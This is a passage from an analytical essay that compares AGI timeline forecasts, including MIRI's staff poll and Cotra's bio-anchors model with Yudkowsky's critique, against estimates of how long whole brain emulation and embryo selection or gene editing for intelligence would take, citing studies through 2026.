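The poll shows how much MIRI's researchers disagreed with one another, but not how unsure each of them was, because someone who answers nine years may still see a fair chance that AGI takes forty. The poll also came after 2020, when MIRI was choosing its next plans, and the researchers might have given longer answers then. MIRI said that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had impressed some of its staff more than they expected, and that this had made people with already short timelines more pessimistic. MIRI summed up its view by saying that AGI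 might be only a few years away and no longer seemed likely to be thirty or more.

### Cotra's forecast

Ajeya Cotra wrote the best-known forecast of the time in 2020 for Open Philanthropy, a large grant-making organisation. She put the chance of transformative AI, roughly AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did, at 10 per cent by 2031, 50 per cent by 2052 and almost 80 per cent by 2100. Soares thought AGI by 2070 was more likely than Cotra thought transformative AI was by 2100.

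The blogger Scott Alexander explains the two halves of Cotra's method in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026). Cotra first estimated how much computation it would take to train such an AI. Nobody knew, so she took several guesses from biology, which she called anchors. The main ones start from the computing power of a human brain and work out how much training an artificial network of similar power would need, which depends on whether the AI must learn to plan over seconds, weeks or years. The most extreme anchor counts the computation done by every animal brain in evolutionary history, about 10^45 operations. She gave each anchor a weight and combined them.

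She then projected how much computation developers would have. This depends on how much they spend, how fast chips get cheaper, and how fast better algorithms reduce the computation needed for a given result. Together these make up what forecasters call effective compute. If AGI needs R times as much effective compute as the largest model of 2020, and the supply grows by a factor of g each year, the wait is

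log R / log g years.

The largest model of 2020, GPT-3, took about 10^23 operations to train. If AGI takes 10^35, then R is 10^12, a million million.

### "The trick that never works"

Yudkowsky thought the method worthless. In his view, the date of AGI depends on three things: how much computing power people have, how much they know about building minds, and how much computing power they would need at each level of knowledge. Forecasters can graph only the first, and not knowing even one of the others is enough to ruin the forecast.

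He argued that brains can't fill the gap because an AGI will use computation in a completely different way. A brain runs on about 20 watts, he noted, but nobody would predict that AGI will arrive when engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts. That prediction looks absurd because people know how differently brains and chips use energy. He thought the argument from computation would look just as absurd to someone who knew how an AGI worked.

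He also pointed to the method's history. By his account, the roboticist Hans Moravec calculated in 1988 that supercomputers would match the brain by about 2010 and concluded that strong AI would arrive then. Supercomputers reached Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power in 2008, but strong AI did not follow. The writer Charles Platt had already joked that forecasters always put AI thirty years away, and Cotra's median in 2020 was also about thirty years away.

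Yudkowsky also thought her dates were too late. He argued that knowledge accumulates and researchers look for the easiest way to reach a goal, so over three decades they would probably find a better approach than the one her estimate assumed. His imagined opponent points out that if the estimate is meaningless, he cannot also know that it is too late. Yudkowsky accepted this. He maintained that the method gives almost no information about the date, and presented his expectation of earlier AGI as a separate view.

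In the replies to Yudkowsky's essay, Carl Shulman made a strong case for forecasting from computing power. He argued that the computing power available to AI researchers had grown by many orders of magnitude, while the number of researchers had grown by only a few. Hardware seemed to explain more of the progress than labour did, so he thought forecasters should give it the most attention. Others thought Yudkowsky had misread Moravec. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano understood Moravec to expect the big effects of AI somewhere between 2010 and 2030, with wide margins. Another commenter found a passage in Moravec's 1988 book headed "Human equivalence in 40 years", which would mean 2028. If that reading is right, Yudkowsky's leading example of a failed forecast may turn out to be one of the best anyone has made about AI.

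### How the two sides have fared

Cotra's median has not held up. She moved it to about 2040 in 2022, and by early 2026 Alexander considered even 2043 rather late. He attributes the error mostly to her estimate that better algorithms would make training about 30 per cent more efficient each year, when the true figure was about 200 per cent. She had relied mainly on a paper about an old image-recognition task, where researchers had already found the easy improvements, and had acknowledged spending less time on this part of the model than on any other.

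In Cotra's inputs, effective compute grew about 3.6-fold a year, but actual growth was about 10.7-fold. Under the formula, a gap of 10^12 takes about 22 years to close at a steady 3.6-fold a year and about 12 years at 10.7-fold. Cotra's own dates are later than this because she used a range of gaps and her growth rates changed over time. When John Crox put measured growth rates into Tom Davidson's updated version of the model, it gave 2030.

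Yudkowsky was right that Cotra's dates were too late, but her method was much better than he said, because it gives a sensible date once its inputs are corrected. He had also suspected that a scaled-up GPT would stall at about the level he imagined for GPT-4, and he expected new kinds of AI to make Cotra's calculation irrelevant. Alexander finds that progress has instead been fairly smooth and has come mostly from more computation, without a change of that size. He credits Yudkowsky with one good argument, that AGI would come before 2050 because either the current approach would succeed quickly or people would find another one.

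For MIRI's choice of plans, the date of AGI's arrival matters more than how it was forecast. An institute that trusted Cotra's median in 2020 would have planned for about 32 years. MIRI's leaders planned for considerably less, and they seem to have been closer to the truth.

### Forecasts in 2026

MIRI's dates no longer look unusual. In 2026 Alexander put the range of current opinion at the late 2020s to the 2040s, with later dates coming mainly from people who expect the current approach to AI to fail. Bensinger's two scenarios and the 2032 median of MIRI's poll all fall within that range. Alexander also thought 2030, the result of Crox's corrected calculation, matched the general mood.

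Alexander also cites the evaluation group METR, which rates AI models by how long the tasks they can complete would take a person. When he wrote, the best models were about to reach a full day. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, guessed that AI would start to improve itself in earnest once it could handle tasks of a few weeks to a few months. He warns that this guess does not translate exactly onto METR's scale.

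Some people are still betting against very rapid change. In August 2026 William MacAskill and two others staked $60,000 that US output per head, after inflation, would rise by at least 15 per cent within a single year by the end of 2033. The economist Benjamin Moll and a partner put up $240,000 against them, according to *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026). At those odds MacAskill's side profits on average if the chance is above 20 per cent, so he can take the bet even if he thinks he will probably lose. Unlike Caplan's $100, the stakes are large enough to suggest that both sides are serious. But the bet is about growth, and someone could expect AGI by 2030 and still side with Moll if they thought that factories, hospitals and regulators would take years to use it.

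## How long whole brain emulation would take

Most of the dates MIRI's staff gave for AGI were within a few decades, and some were within a decade. On that schedule, emulation has an advantage over the genetic routes because an emulated researcher would start work as an adult.

### From a preserved brain to a running model

Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, describe the methods in detail. For one person, the process would go roughly like this:

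1. Technicians fix the brain's structure with chemicals and cut it into sections tens of nanometres thick (a nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre). This destroys the brain.
2. Microscopes photograph every section finely enough to show the synapses, the junctions where neurons pass signals to one another.
3. Software aligns the images and traces each neuron through them. People then proofread the result, looking for places where the software has broken one neuron into pieces or joined two together. The finished wiring diagram is a connectome.
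4. Researchers infer how each cell and synapse behaves, including whether it excites or inhibits its neighbours, how strongly, and how it changes with experience. Electron microscopes show the shapes of cells but very little of the chemistry that determines this.
5. A computer runs all the modelled neurons together, ideally with a simulated body that supplies sensations and carries out movements.
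6. Researchers compare the model's activity and behaviour with recordings from living animals, and correct whatever fails to match.

The last step is to distinguish an emulation from a good imitation. In *Whole Brain Emulation*, Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) reserved "emulation" for a model that gives the same outputs as the brain through the same internal causes. Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate the difference with a language model trained on someone's diary. It might copy the writer's style very well, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it would probably invent one. An emulation would either have the memory or report that it had none. An imitation is most likely to fail on problems that the original person had never met, and alignment research would consist largely of such problems.

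### The size of the job

Neuroscientists practise on small animals. The table uses figures from Zanichelli and colleagues, and assumes images with a resolution of 10 nanometres.

| Animal | Neurons | Image data | Wiring mapped so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm (*C. elegans*) | 300 | 4–12 terabytes for the whole body | Complete, in about ten animals |
| Fruit fly | 140,000 | 80 terabytes | Complete |
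| Mouse | 70 million | 1 million terabytes | One cubic millimetre, about 0.2 per cent |
| Human | 86 billion | 2–2.8 billion terabytes | One cubic millimetre, mostly not proofread |

Estimates of the number of synapses in a human brain run from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. Maximilian Schons, who led the 2025 report, estimates in his essay *Building Brains on a Computer* (2026) that even with the simplest kind of model neuron, a human-scale model would need about 10^19 operations a second, one to three petabytes of memory, and some 20,000 GPUs. The chips would spend most of their time moving data. AI companies already build data centres this large, so computing power is not the main obstacle.

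In 2024, researchers at Fudan University in China simulated a network of 86 billion neurons, as many as a human brain has, on about 14,000 GPUs. It ran at roughly 1/120th of natural speed, for about five minutes of brain time. The researchers had no wiring diagram, so they extrapolated the connections from an MRI scan of one of their own team, which was far too coarse to show individual cells. They also gave each neuron only about 600 synapses, a tenth to a fifth of the real number. The experiment shows that computers can handle a network of this size, but the network was not a copy of a particular person's brain.

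Emulations would probably not reach the thousandfold speed that Salamon imagined. The LessWrong essay *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* (2026) puts the limit at about five times natural speed with current connections between chips. The model must update every neuron each tenth of a millisecond of brain time, and all the chips must exchange results before the next update. At a hundred times natural speed, each update would have to finish in one microsecond, about the time a message takes to cross the network and return. If that is right, emulation would shorten W, the years of research that follow, by a modest factor.

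### Dates from before 2022

Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap grew out of a two-day workshop in Oxford in May 2007, according to the Alignment Forum's *Brain emulation roadmap*. Experts in neuroscience, brain scanning, computing and nanotechnology discussed what would have to happen before emulation became feasible. The roadmap lists several levels of detail that a model might need. Connections and simple neurons might be enough, or the model might need the state of every membrane or the concentrations of chemicals around each synapse. How long emulation would take depends heavily on which level is needed.

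Bostrom estimated in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* that incremental progress could deliver the necessary technologies by "very roughly mid-century", as *Superintelligence Reading Group 3* summarises it. In 2021 that was about 30 years away. The estimate assumes that emulation requires no conceptual breakthrough, and that Richard Jones is wrong that it requires simulating molecules.

Bostrom and Vincent Müller asked several groups which approaches might contribute most to human-level machine intelligence, and let them choose more than one. Brain emulation was included by 46 per cent of respondents at conferences on AGI, but by none of the respondents from the hundred most cited authors in AI. The question was about building AI, so the answers are not direct evidence about dates, but they suggest that mainstream AI researchers did not expect emulation to be the first route to succeed.

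A more careful estimate appeared in 2023, when the Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity, examined what it would take to map a mouse brain's wiring. According to Schons's summary, twenty electron microscopes would run for about five years, at a cost of $200–300 million. Proofreading would cost another $7–21 billion, and the whole project could take 17 years. A project begun in 2023 might therefore have finished around 2040, and it would have produced only a map of a mouse brain. A human brain has more than a thousand times as many neurons. Schons remembers that these numbers made emulation seem absurd to him. They also make Bostrom's mid-century estimate look optimistic for the technology of the time.

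### The worm that nobody has emulated

Biologists published the first wiring diagram of the roundworm's nervous system in 1986, after 15 years of work. They traced its neurons by hand with coloured pens and pieced the diagram together from five animals. Sceptics often point out that, four decades later, nobody has produced a convincing simulation of the worm.

The most advanced attempt is BAAIWorm, which Zhao and colleagues introduced in 2024. It models 136 of the worm's 300 neurons in fine detail, with 14 types of ion channel (the pores that carry electrical current through a cell's membrane), and connects them to a simulated body with 96 muscles. The team checked five of the modelled neurons against electrical recordings and inferred the settings of the rest by grouping similar cells. They then adjusted the synapses until the network's activity resembled that of real worms. The simulated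 worm crawls towards an attractive chemical in a realistic zigzag, but it can do little else and cannot learn.

Schons blames the lack of data. Researchers have never recorded all 300 of the worm's neurons at once. The best recordings capture about half of them for a few minutes in worms held still. When the worm can move, they capture less than a third, because its body bends into shapes that tracking software can't follow. If he is right, the worm's history reflects how little anyone has measured, and more money would help.

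The results of another experiment are harder to explain by missing recordings. Randi and colleagues (2023) used light to activate individual neurons in the worm's head and measured how the others responded, covering 23,433 pairs. The signals often took different routes from those predicted from the wiring. Neurons also release chemicals that reach cells they have no synapse with. A wiring diagram leaves this out, so even a perfect connectome would not be enough to emulate a worm. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, no published model of the worm includes these chemicals. The worm may, however, rely on this kind of signalling more than other animals do.

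### A fly's brain and a speck of a mouse's

Work on the fruit fly has gone much better. In 2024 the FlyWire project completed the wiring diagram of an adult female's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons and more than 50 million synapses. Software did most of the tracing, and correcting it took 33 person-years.

Philip Shiu and colleagues then turned the diagram into a working model. Each simulated neuron simply added up its inputs, leaked charge, and fired when it reached a threshold. The team based the strength of each connection on its number of synapses, and used a separate prediction of each cell's chemistry to decide whether it excited or inhibited its neighbours. They adjusted only one number, the overall strength of a synapse, so that activating the fly's sugar sensors made a neuron that extends its mouthpart fire at about 80 per cent of its maximum rate. They then stimulated or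 silenced other neurons in the model and compared the results with experiments on real flies. The model was right in 91 per cent of 164 predictions.

That is surprisingly good for such a crude model, and it suggests that some useful predictions don't require simulating molecules. But Shiu's team tested it mainly on two simple behaviours, feeding and grooming. The simulated neurons are silent unless stimulated, and the model cannot reproduce learning, flight or courtship. Shiu also co-wrote the 2025 report, so its favourable account of this work is not independent.

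A consortium called MICrONS recorded about 75,000 neurons in the visual cortex of a living mouse over six days, then scanned a cubic millimetre of the same tissue. The results, published in 2025, cover about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. Researchers need both activity and wiring from the same tissue to learn how one determines the other. Proofreading the wiring takes much longer than scanning it, and by January 2025 people had corrected only about 1,700 of the long fibres that carry signals out of the neurons.

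Some impressive results from 2025 don't use the brain's wiring. Wang and colleagues used recordings from the visual cortex of mice to train an artificial neural network that predicted how real neurons would respond to new videos. Vaxenburg and colleagues built a virtual fly that walks and flies like a real one, controlled by a network trained to imitate real flies' movements. Both are simulations by Sandberg and Bostrom's definition. They show that AI is getting better at imitating brains, which is different from copying them.

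The next important test is a larval zebrafish, which has about 100,000 neurons. A team from Harvard, Google and the Janelia research campus recorded the activity of about 70,000 of them during behaviour and then scanned the same fish. They expected to finish its connectome in 2026, after spending more than $10 million since 2019.

### What money and time would fix

Scanning brains and tracing their neurons has become much cheaper. Mapping the first worm connectome cost about $16,500 per neuron, while recent projects on small animals cost about $100 per neuron. Rodent neurons are larger and more branched, so proofreading alone costs about $1,000 per neuron. To map a whole connectome for a billion dollars, the full cost per neuron would have to fall to about $10 for a mouse and one cent for a human.

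Schons thinks three recent advances make the mouse affordable:

- Expansion microscopy soaks tissue in a polymer that swells it up to twenty times in each direction, so that ordinary light microscopes can trace its neurons. It also lets researchers stain particular proteins, which electron microscopes mostly miss.
- The non-profit E11 Bio gives each neuron its own combination of proteins, which show up as a colour code. Software can then recognise pieces of the same cell even across a gap.
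- Google's PATHFINDER software has learned what real neurons look like and rejects implausible joins. It cuts human proofreading about eightyfold.

He estimates that with these, a mouse connectome would take about five years and cost $100 million, though later in the same essay he puts the first one in the low hundreds of millions. The higher figure is easier to believe. Dividing the Wellcome Trust's proofreading bill by 80 gives $90–260 million, and adding its imaging costs brings the total to roughly $300–550 million. Reaching $100 million would also require much cheaper imaging.

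For a human brain, Schons multiplies by a thousand and gets about $100 billion for the first connectome. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* gives a similar figure for electron microscopy, which would need 190,000 machine-years, or 19,000 microscopes running for ten years. It also estimates that expansion microscopy could take 16,000 machine-years and cost about $4 billion. That depends on combining the fastest existing microscopes with the best existing way of preparing tissue, which nobody has yet done at the required resolution. The essay's figures are rough calculations made with the help of an AI model, and the difference between $4 billion and $100 billion is a fair measure of how uncertain they are.

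The scan itself would not necessarily take long. The chemistry would take several weeks, and the rest of the time would depend on the number of machines. A government that treated the scan as a wartime project could probably scan a human brain within a few years of perfecting the method.

### What nobody yet knows how to do

A complete scan would still leave step 4, working out how the cells behave. In a worm or a young fish, researchers can hope to record nearly every neuron and fit the model to the recordings. They can't do this in a mouse, because brain tissue scatters light and microscopes can pick out single cells only to a depth of 1 to 1.5 millimetres. Zanichelli and colleagues expect that complete recordings of a human brain will never be feasible. Researchers would have to infer how the cells behave from their structure and chemistry, which Zanichelli's team calls an unsolved challenge.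 The team proposes learning the relationship in small animals and applying it to large ones. This is sensible, but nobody knows how well a relationship learned in flies would hold in humans.

It is also unclear which details of the brain matter. A scan that misses an important protein cannot be repeated on the same brain. Zanichelli and colleagues say that a model might need to include hormones, the diffusion of signalling chemicals and the brain's non-neuronal cells, among other things, and that only experiments can show which of these it needs.

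Learning is probably the hardest part. Most existing models keep synapse strengths fixed, so they can process information for a short time but cannot form lasting memories. To model learning, researchers would need to know how each kind of synapse changes over hours and days. They cannot watch this across an intact brain, because the microscopes that show synapses in enough detail destroy the tissue. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* argues that small errors in modeling these changes could do a lot of damage. People who lose large amounts of brain tissue can often still think and speak, but sedatives impair memory and a lack of sleep disrupts learning, so a slightly wrong model might resemble a permanently drugged person.

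One way to get the missing rules is to grow neurons in dishes, stimulate them, and then examine their molecules. The same essay estimates that a million such measurements would cost about $100 million, and a hundred million would cost $5–10 billion. A rich sponsor could pay for either, but nobody knows how many measurements are needed or whether neurons in a dish learn as they do in a brain.

Salamon guessed that interpreting the scans would be the bottleneck, and her guess looks right. Researchers have since gone from mapping the wiring of one composite worm to mapping that of whole flies, but there is still no working emulation of the worm.

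### A crash programme

In 2023 the researcher David Dalrymple, known as davidad, gave a talk on what he called the first concrete plan he had seen that might produce human uploads before 2040, given unlimited funding. Its headline estimates were 15 years and about $500 billion. *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?* (2023) records his discussion of the plan with Sandberg, Lisa Thiergart of MIRI and the LessWrong writer who organised the exchange.

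Davidad first argued that a scan can skip the DNA and most of the cell's interior and concentrate on synapses and membranes. People react quickly, so single neurons must respond even faster. In that time, chemicals can diffuse only across the tiny gap at a synapse, so all other signaling must be electrical, and voltage differences exist only across membranes.

He then warned against concluding that membrane shapes are enough. Proteins in the membrane turn chemical signals into electrical ones, and he guessed that at least dozens of kinds behave differently enough to matter. The scan would have to measure how densely each kind covers each part of each neuron. Davidad thought this measurement was the most likely blocker, at about 70 per cent. He suggested staining the tissue with one set of fluorescent tags, washing them out and repeating with the next set, or fusing several coloured molecules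 into a single tag. By 2024 another group had imaged more than 20 proteins in one piece of mouse brain by repeated staining, so the first idea works on a small scale.

A reader objected that the argument covers only quick reactions. Most thinking that people care about takes more than five minutes and may depend on lasting changes at the synapses. This objection raises the learning problem again, because a copy that could not form new memories would do alignment research poorly.

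The organiser pressed davidad for a cost estimate, and he worked one out on the spot:

- A human brain and spinal cord fill about 1,400 cubic centimetres. Expanded 11 times in each direction, they fill about 1.9 cubic metres.
- One light-sheet microscope covers about 10^-14 cubic metres a second, so the scan takes 1.9 × 10^14 microscope-seconds.
- Ten years is about 3 × 10^8 seconds, so finishing in ten years takes about 600,000 microscopes.
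- At $200,000 each, they cost $120 billion.

Mass production should make the microscopes cheaper. If the price falls by a fifth each time the number built doubles, the last ones would cost 1.4 per cent as much as the first. Davidad's assumptions amount to six million machine-years, compared with 16,000 in the 2026 estimate, almost entirely because he assumes slower microscopes.

He also estimated that a scan using X-rays from a synchrotron, a type of particle accelerator, would cost about $3 billion for 300 beamlines. X-ray imaging can distinguish very few tags, so this works only if the proteins at a synapse can be inferred from its size and the shape of its cell. Testing this would first require solving the tagging problem on samples from every part of the brain.

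Sandberg's main worry was that poor organisation might keep the project from connecting experiments on living tissue, scans and simulations closely enough for each to correct the others. A team could then keep adjusting a flexible model until it fitted the data very well, without noticing that the model was wrong. Davidad answered that researchers could practise on organoids, small clumps of human neurons grown in a laboratory. They could record a clump while it was alive, scan it, and check whether the model reproduced the recording.

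Thiergart was less sure that studying small pieces of a brain would help explain the whole. Some processes might exist only at the scale of a complete brain, and non-neuronal cells might also affect the signals. She noted that efforts to emulate the worm were taking longer than experts had predicted, though they had few people and little money. She also looked for ways to speed up the project, such as engineering transparent organoids, or scanning only part of the brain and using AI to fill in the gaps.

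Both questioned whether researchers could find the right things to measure within 15 years, though neither called the plan impossible. Spending $500 billion would not guarantee that researchers found them in time.

### Lead times in 2021 and in 2026

Schons now expects an accurate emulation of an animal with fewer than a million neurons, such as a fly or a young fish, within three to eight years. If that succeeds, he optimistically estimates that a mouse emulation could follow in the 2030s for about $1 billion, and a human one in the late 2040s for tens of billions of dollars. He says the human date could easily slip by 20 to 50 years. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* also puts a human emulation a few decades away, but it adds little independent support because one of the institute's scientists co-wrote the 2025 report.

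More money would bring these dates forward. Fewer than 500 people work directly on emulation, and *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* guesses that they have tens of millions of dollars a year between them. Schons doubts that AI can speed up the whole process, because much of the work is handling tissue and waiting for chemical reactions. The 2026 essay estimates that emulation would take at least about a year even if a superintelligent AI did the research. That might fit into the two years that Yudkowsky allowed after the first AGI, but emulation would no longer be a human-first route.

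Someone planning in 2021 who trusted Bostrom's mid-century estimate could reasonably have expected whole brain emulation to take about 30 years. A crash programme like davidad's might have reduced that to between 15 and 20 years, but nobody was offering to fund one. There was no clear upper limit, because there was no estimate of when the problem of inferring behaviour from structure would be solved.

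As of 2026, the optimistic estimate for whole brain emulation is 20 to 25 years, and Schons's margin of error extends it to between 40 and 75 years. The expected date has hardly moved since 2014. Schons's estimate is for a generic human brain, which researchers would assemble from many people's data. Copying a particular alignment researcher, with their memories and ability to learn intact, would be harder, and Schons gives no date for that.

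## How long embryo selection and heritable gene editing would take

Clinics can already perform embryo selection, the simplest genetic route, whereas brain emulation is not yet possible. But most of the wait comes after the technical work, while the children grow up. A single round of selection also adds only a few IQ points, and larger gains depend on techniques that nobody has yet made work in humans.

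### What a polygenic score measures

To build a polygenic score for intelligence, geneticists compare the DNA of hundreds of thousands of people with their results on cognitive tests. They estimate how much each of millions of genetic variants raises or lowers the test result on average. Nearly all the effects are tiny, and a person's score is the sum of the effects of the variants they carry.

The usual measure of a score's accuracy is R², the share of the differences between people that it predicts. *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility* (Karavani, Zuk and colleagues, 2019) used a score for height with an R² of about 24 per cent and a score for IQ with an R² of only 4.3 per cent.

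In IVF, a clinic fertilises several eggs in the laboratory and usually transfers one embryo at a time, so it has to choose which to transfer first, as the pseudonymous LessWrong writer GeneSmith points out in *How to have Polygenically Screened Children*. Clinics normally choose by examining the embryos under a microscope. A laboratory can instead read the DNA of a few cells from each embryo and rank the embryos by genetic score.

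### The gain from picking the best embryo

IQ tests are scaled to have a standard deviation of 15 points. If a genetic score predicts a share R² of the variance in IQ, its predictions have a standard deviation of 15√R² points across the population. One couple's embryos differ less because they have the same parents. Only half of the score's variance is within families, so their predictions have a standard deviation of 15√(R²/2) points.

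Now let the couple pick the highest-scoring of n embryos. Write E(n) for the average value of the largest of n random draws from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The expected gain over picking an embryo at random is then

15 × E(n) × √(R²/2) IQ points.

For ten embryos, E(n) is 1.54. If the score predicts 10 per cent of the variance, √(0.10/2) is about 0.22 and the gain is about 5 points.

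Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom got a much larger figure in their 2014 paper on embryo selection. Shulman co-wrote it while he was a research fellow at MIRI, according to MIRI's *New Paper* (2013), so the institute had studied this route closely. Their main result, reported in the blog post *Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016), was that the best of ten embryos gains 11.5 IQ points. They simulated ten million couples and assumed that the predicted IQs of siblings have a standard deviation of 7.5 points. The formula gives the same gain, since 7.5 × 1.54 is 11.5. But a spread of 7.5 points requires a nearly perfect score, with an R² of 50 per cent, which is more than ten times what Karavani's team had five years later.

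The blogger Gwern Branwen took a middle position in *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, arguing that common genetic variants could predict at least 33 per cent of the variance in existing test results. The table shows the formula's result under each assumption.

| Share of IQ variance predicted | Best of 5 | Best of 10 | Best of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3% (Karavani and colleagues) | 2.6 points | 3.4 | 5.5 |
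| 10% | 3.9 | 5.2 | 8.4 |
| 33% (Branwen) | 7.1 | 9.4 | 15.3 |
| 50% (Shulman and Bostrom) | 8.7 | 11.5 | 18.8 |

Extra embryos help little, because the best of a hundred is not much further out on the bell curve than the best of ten. A better score helps more, but R² must quadruple for the gain to double. Karavani's team calculated that a study of ten million people would raise the gain from ten embryos to about 7 points. *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* reports a lower figure from a simulation, 6 points, even with the best score that the usual kind of genetic study could ever produce.

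### Why couples would gain less than this

The formula assumes that a score predicts differences between siblings as well as it predicts differences between strangers, but scores for intelligence work less well between siblings. Parents who carry variants linked to high test results also tend to have more money and education, and part of the score's accuracy among strangers comes from predicting those advantages. All of a couple's embryos would grow up in the same home, so that part doesn't help in choosing between them.

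*Polygenic Score Prediction Within and Between Sibling Pairs for Intelligence, Cognitive Abilities* (Lin, Procopio and colleagues, 2025) compared how well polygenic scores predict differences between unrelated people and between siblings, using 3,306 pairs of fraternal twins in England and Wales, who are no more alike genetically than other siblings. Among unrelated adults, a polygenic score one standard deviation higher went with an intelligence result 0.30 standard deviations higher. Between twins, it went with a result 0.15 standard deviations higher. For height, the effect between twins was almost nine-tenths of the effect among unrelated adults.

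Replacing √R² in the formula with the figure for siblings allows for this. With ten embryos, a figure of 0.30 would give 4.9 points, and 0.15 would give 2.4.

Herasight, an embryo-screening company, reports a better score. It tested the score on 4,642 pairs of British siblings whose data it had not used to build it, and the effect fell only from 0.41 among unrelated people to 0.36 between siblings. With an effect of that size, choosing the best of ten embryos would gain about 5.8 IQ points. The company also argues that the test it used, 13 questions answered in a few minutes, is too noisy to show the full effect. Correcting for the noise raises the gain to about 7.4 points.

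Herasight has a product to sell and keeps its method secret, and one of the three reviewers of its paper wanted the journal to reject it for that reason. But the sibling result was about the same in 736 pairs of American children. The score is weaker for people of other ancestries, with about two-thirds of its effect in African Americans and 59 per cent in East Asian Americans. Based on the two studies, choosing among ten embryos would probably gain roughly 2 to 7 points.

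Few couples have ten embryos to choose from. A typical IVF cycle produces about five viable ones, and at the age of 40 about 60 per cent of a woman's embryos have the wrong number of chromosomes. The best-scoring embryo may also fail to implant, in which case the couple moves on to the next. If a couple has five embryos and each has an even chance of leading to a birth, the child born will average 0.66 standard deviations above a random embryo, compared with 1.16 if every transfer succeeded. Failed transfers therefore remove over two-fifths of the gain.

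Individual results also vary a great deal. Karavani and colleagues studied 28 large families with grown children to see what would have happened if the parents had selected for height. The child with the highest score was the tallest in only seven families, and was shorter than the sibling average in five. Scores for IQ are less accurate than scores for height, so parents selecting for IQ could expect more misses.

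Parents may care about this more than someone planning for AGI, who needs some exceptional people from any family. A million children would ordinarily include about 32 with an IQ above 160. If the average rose by 5 points and the bell curve kept its shape, there would be about 120. But a million couples would have to take part, and the extra 90 people would be no brighter than people who already exist.

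### What parents could buy

In 2019, the head of a company co-founded by the physicist Stephen Hsu announced that it had already screened human embryos for polygenic traits, according to Biopolitical Times' *Polygenic Traits, Human Embryos, and Eugenic Dreams*. American law did not prohibit this screening. Much of Europe allowed genetic testing of embryos only when the risk of serious disease was high, and Israel and China did not permit selection for traits.

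GeneSmith estimated in 2022 that a young woman willing to go through three rounds of egg collection could raise her child's IQ by about 6 points under ideal conditions. The gain would double to 12 points with a genetic score that predicted 35 per cent of the variance in IQ, which researchers might achieve with data from a million people who had taken good tests. GeneSmith thought that gains of about 22 points might be possible within ten years if laboratories could also choose individual eggs and sperm. These form in groups of four, so reading the DNA of three might reveal the DNA of the fourth without destroying it. GeneSmith expected choosing eggs and sperm to double the gain, but another participant thought it would multiply the gain only by √2, which is right if there are as many eggs and as many sperm to choose from as there would have been embryos.

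By 2025 companies had better polygenic scores, but doctors had not accepted using them to screen embryos. The review *Foretelling the Future* describes polygenic screening as still experimental, with most of the data from models and very little from children. *A context-specific evaluation of polygenic embryo screening*, a study of breast cancer scores in families and embryos, advises against using screening on its own as a routine way to choose embryos. The differences between a couple's embryos were usually modest.

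Researchers also disagree about side effects. Karavani's team warned that some variants linked to higher IQ are also linked to autism and anorexia. Herasight looked for such effects across 20 psychological traits in American children and found no increase in autistic symptoms. That is reassuring about a shift of a few IQ points but provides little evidence about a fifty-point shift.

### Editing many variants at once

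Selection can only choose among the genetic combinations that two parents produce, while editing can go beyond them. In *embryo editing*, Branwen uses a 2015 study in which the most influential variant was worth about half an IQ point. Changing that variant in an embryo that carried the worse version would have gained as much as selection with the weak genetic scores of the time. Each further edit would add to the gain.

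A simplified example with 20,000 variants shows how much room there is above the normal range. If the variants have equal effects on IQ and each is as common as its alternative, a person has two chances to inherit each one, so their genome is like 40,000 coin tosses. The average is 20,000 heads and the standard deviation is 100, so someone with 40,000 heads would be 200 standard deviations above the average. GeneSmith used a similar number of variants to predict an IQ of about 1,700, but granted that it was not clear such a person could exist. The birth canal and the body's energy supply would set limits at a much lower IQ, and even an IQ of 300 would probably require other changes to human biology.

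Around 2025, GeneSmith thought that existing data were enough to edit an embryo to an IQ in the high 100s or low 200s, and that access to test results already held by government biobanks could nearly double the gain. Those IQs are an extrapolation, because the evidence that small genetic effects add up is good only to about two standard deviations from the average, or an IQ of 130. Animal breeders have gone much further with other traits, and modern chickens are about 40 standard deviations heavier than their wild ancestors. But these chickens have serious health problems, which GeneSmith blames on breeders who were willing to trade health for growth.

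Editing also requires better genetic knowledge than selection does. A variant in a polygenic score may have no effect itself and merely sit near one that does. Selecting an embryo brings along both variants, but a clinic that edits has to know which one to change.

The Chinese scientist He Jiankui produced the first children from edited embryos in 2018. He tried to change a single gene, but did not make the intended change cleanly in any of them. Some of the embryos had a mixture of edited and unedited cells. Making hundreds of edits this way would multiply the errors.

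The safer plan is to edit stem cells in a dish, read their DNA, and keep only those in which every change worked. The missing step is turning such a cell into a healthy embryo. Besides its DNA, a cell carries chemical marks that switch genes on and off, and the marks in a stem cell differ from those in a new embryo. GeneSmith said that one promising way of making embryos from stem cells had stalled because it lacked $4 million for testing in primates. Human cloning, which Wei Dai suggested in 2011 as an alternative to selection, faces the same problem with chemical marks. It would not need a genetic score to predict ability, because the donor's ability is already known, but cloned animals have a high risk of being sick or disabled.

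### Breeding in a dish

The other strong version repeats selection over several generations without waiting for anyone to grow up. Shulman first described it in 2009, according to *iterated embryo selection*, an EA Forum entry. A laboratory would:

1. create a set of embryos and pick those with the best scores;
2. take stem cells from them and turn these into eggs and sperm, which Shulman and Bostrom expected to take six months or less;
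3. combine the new eggs and sperm into new embryos;
4. repeat until the changes are large enough, and then transfer an embryo to a mother.

Five rounds would take about two and a half years. They would gain 25 points at 5 points per round, or 57 at Shulman and Bostrom's 11.5. Real gains would shrink in later rounds, as the embryos had fewer differences to select on. The laboratory would also need many donors to avoid inbreeding, so the children would be less closely related to the couples raising them. Shulman and Bostrom thought this might put parents off. The philosopher Robert Sparrow described much the same procedure in *In vitro eugenics* (2013), and expected the necessary eggs and sperm to be available in the "not-too-distant future".

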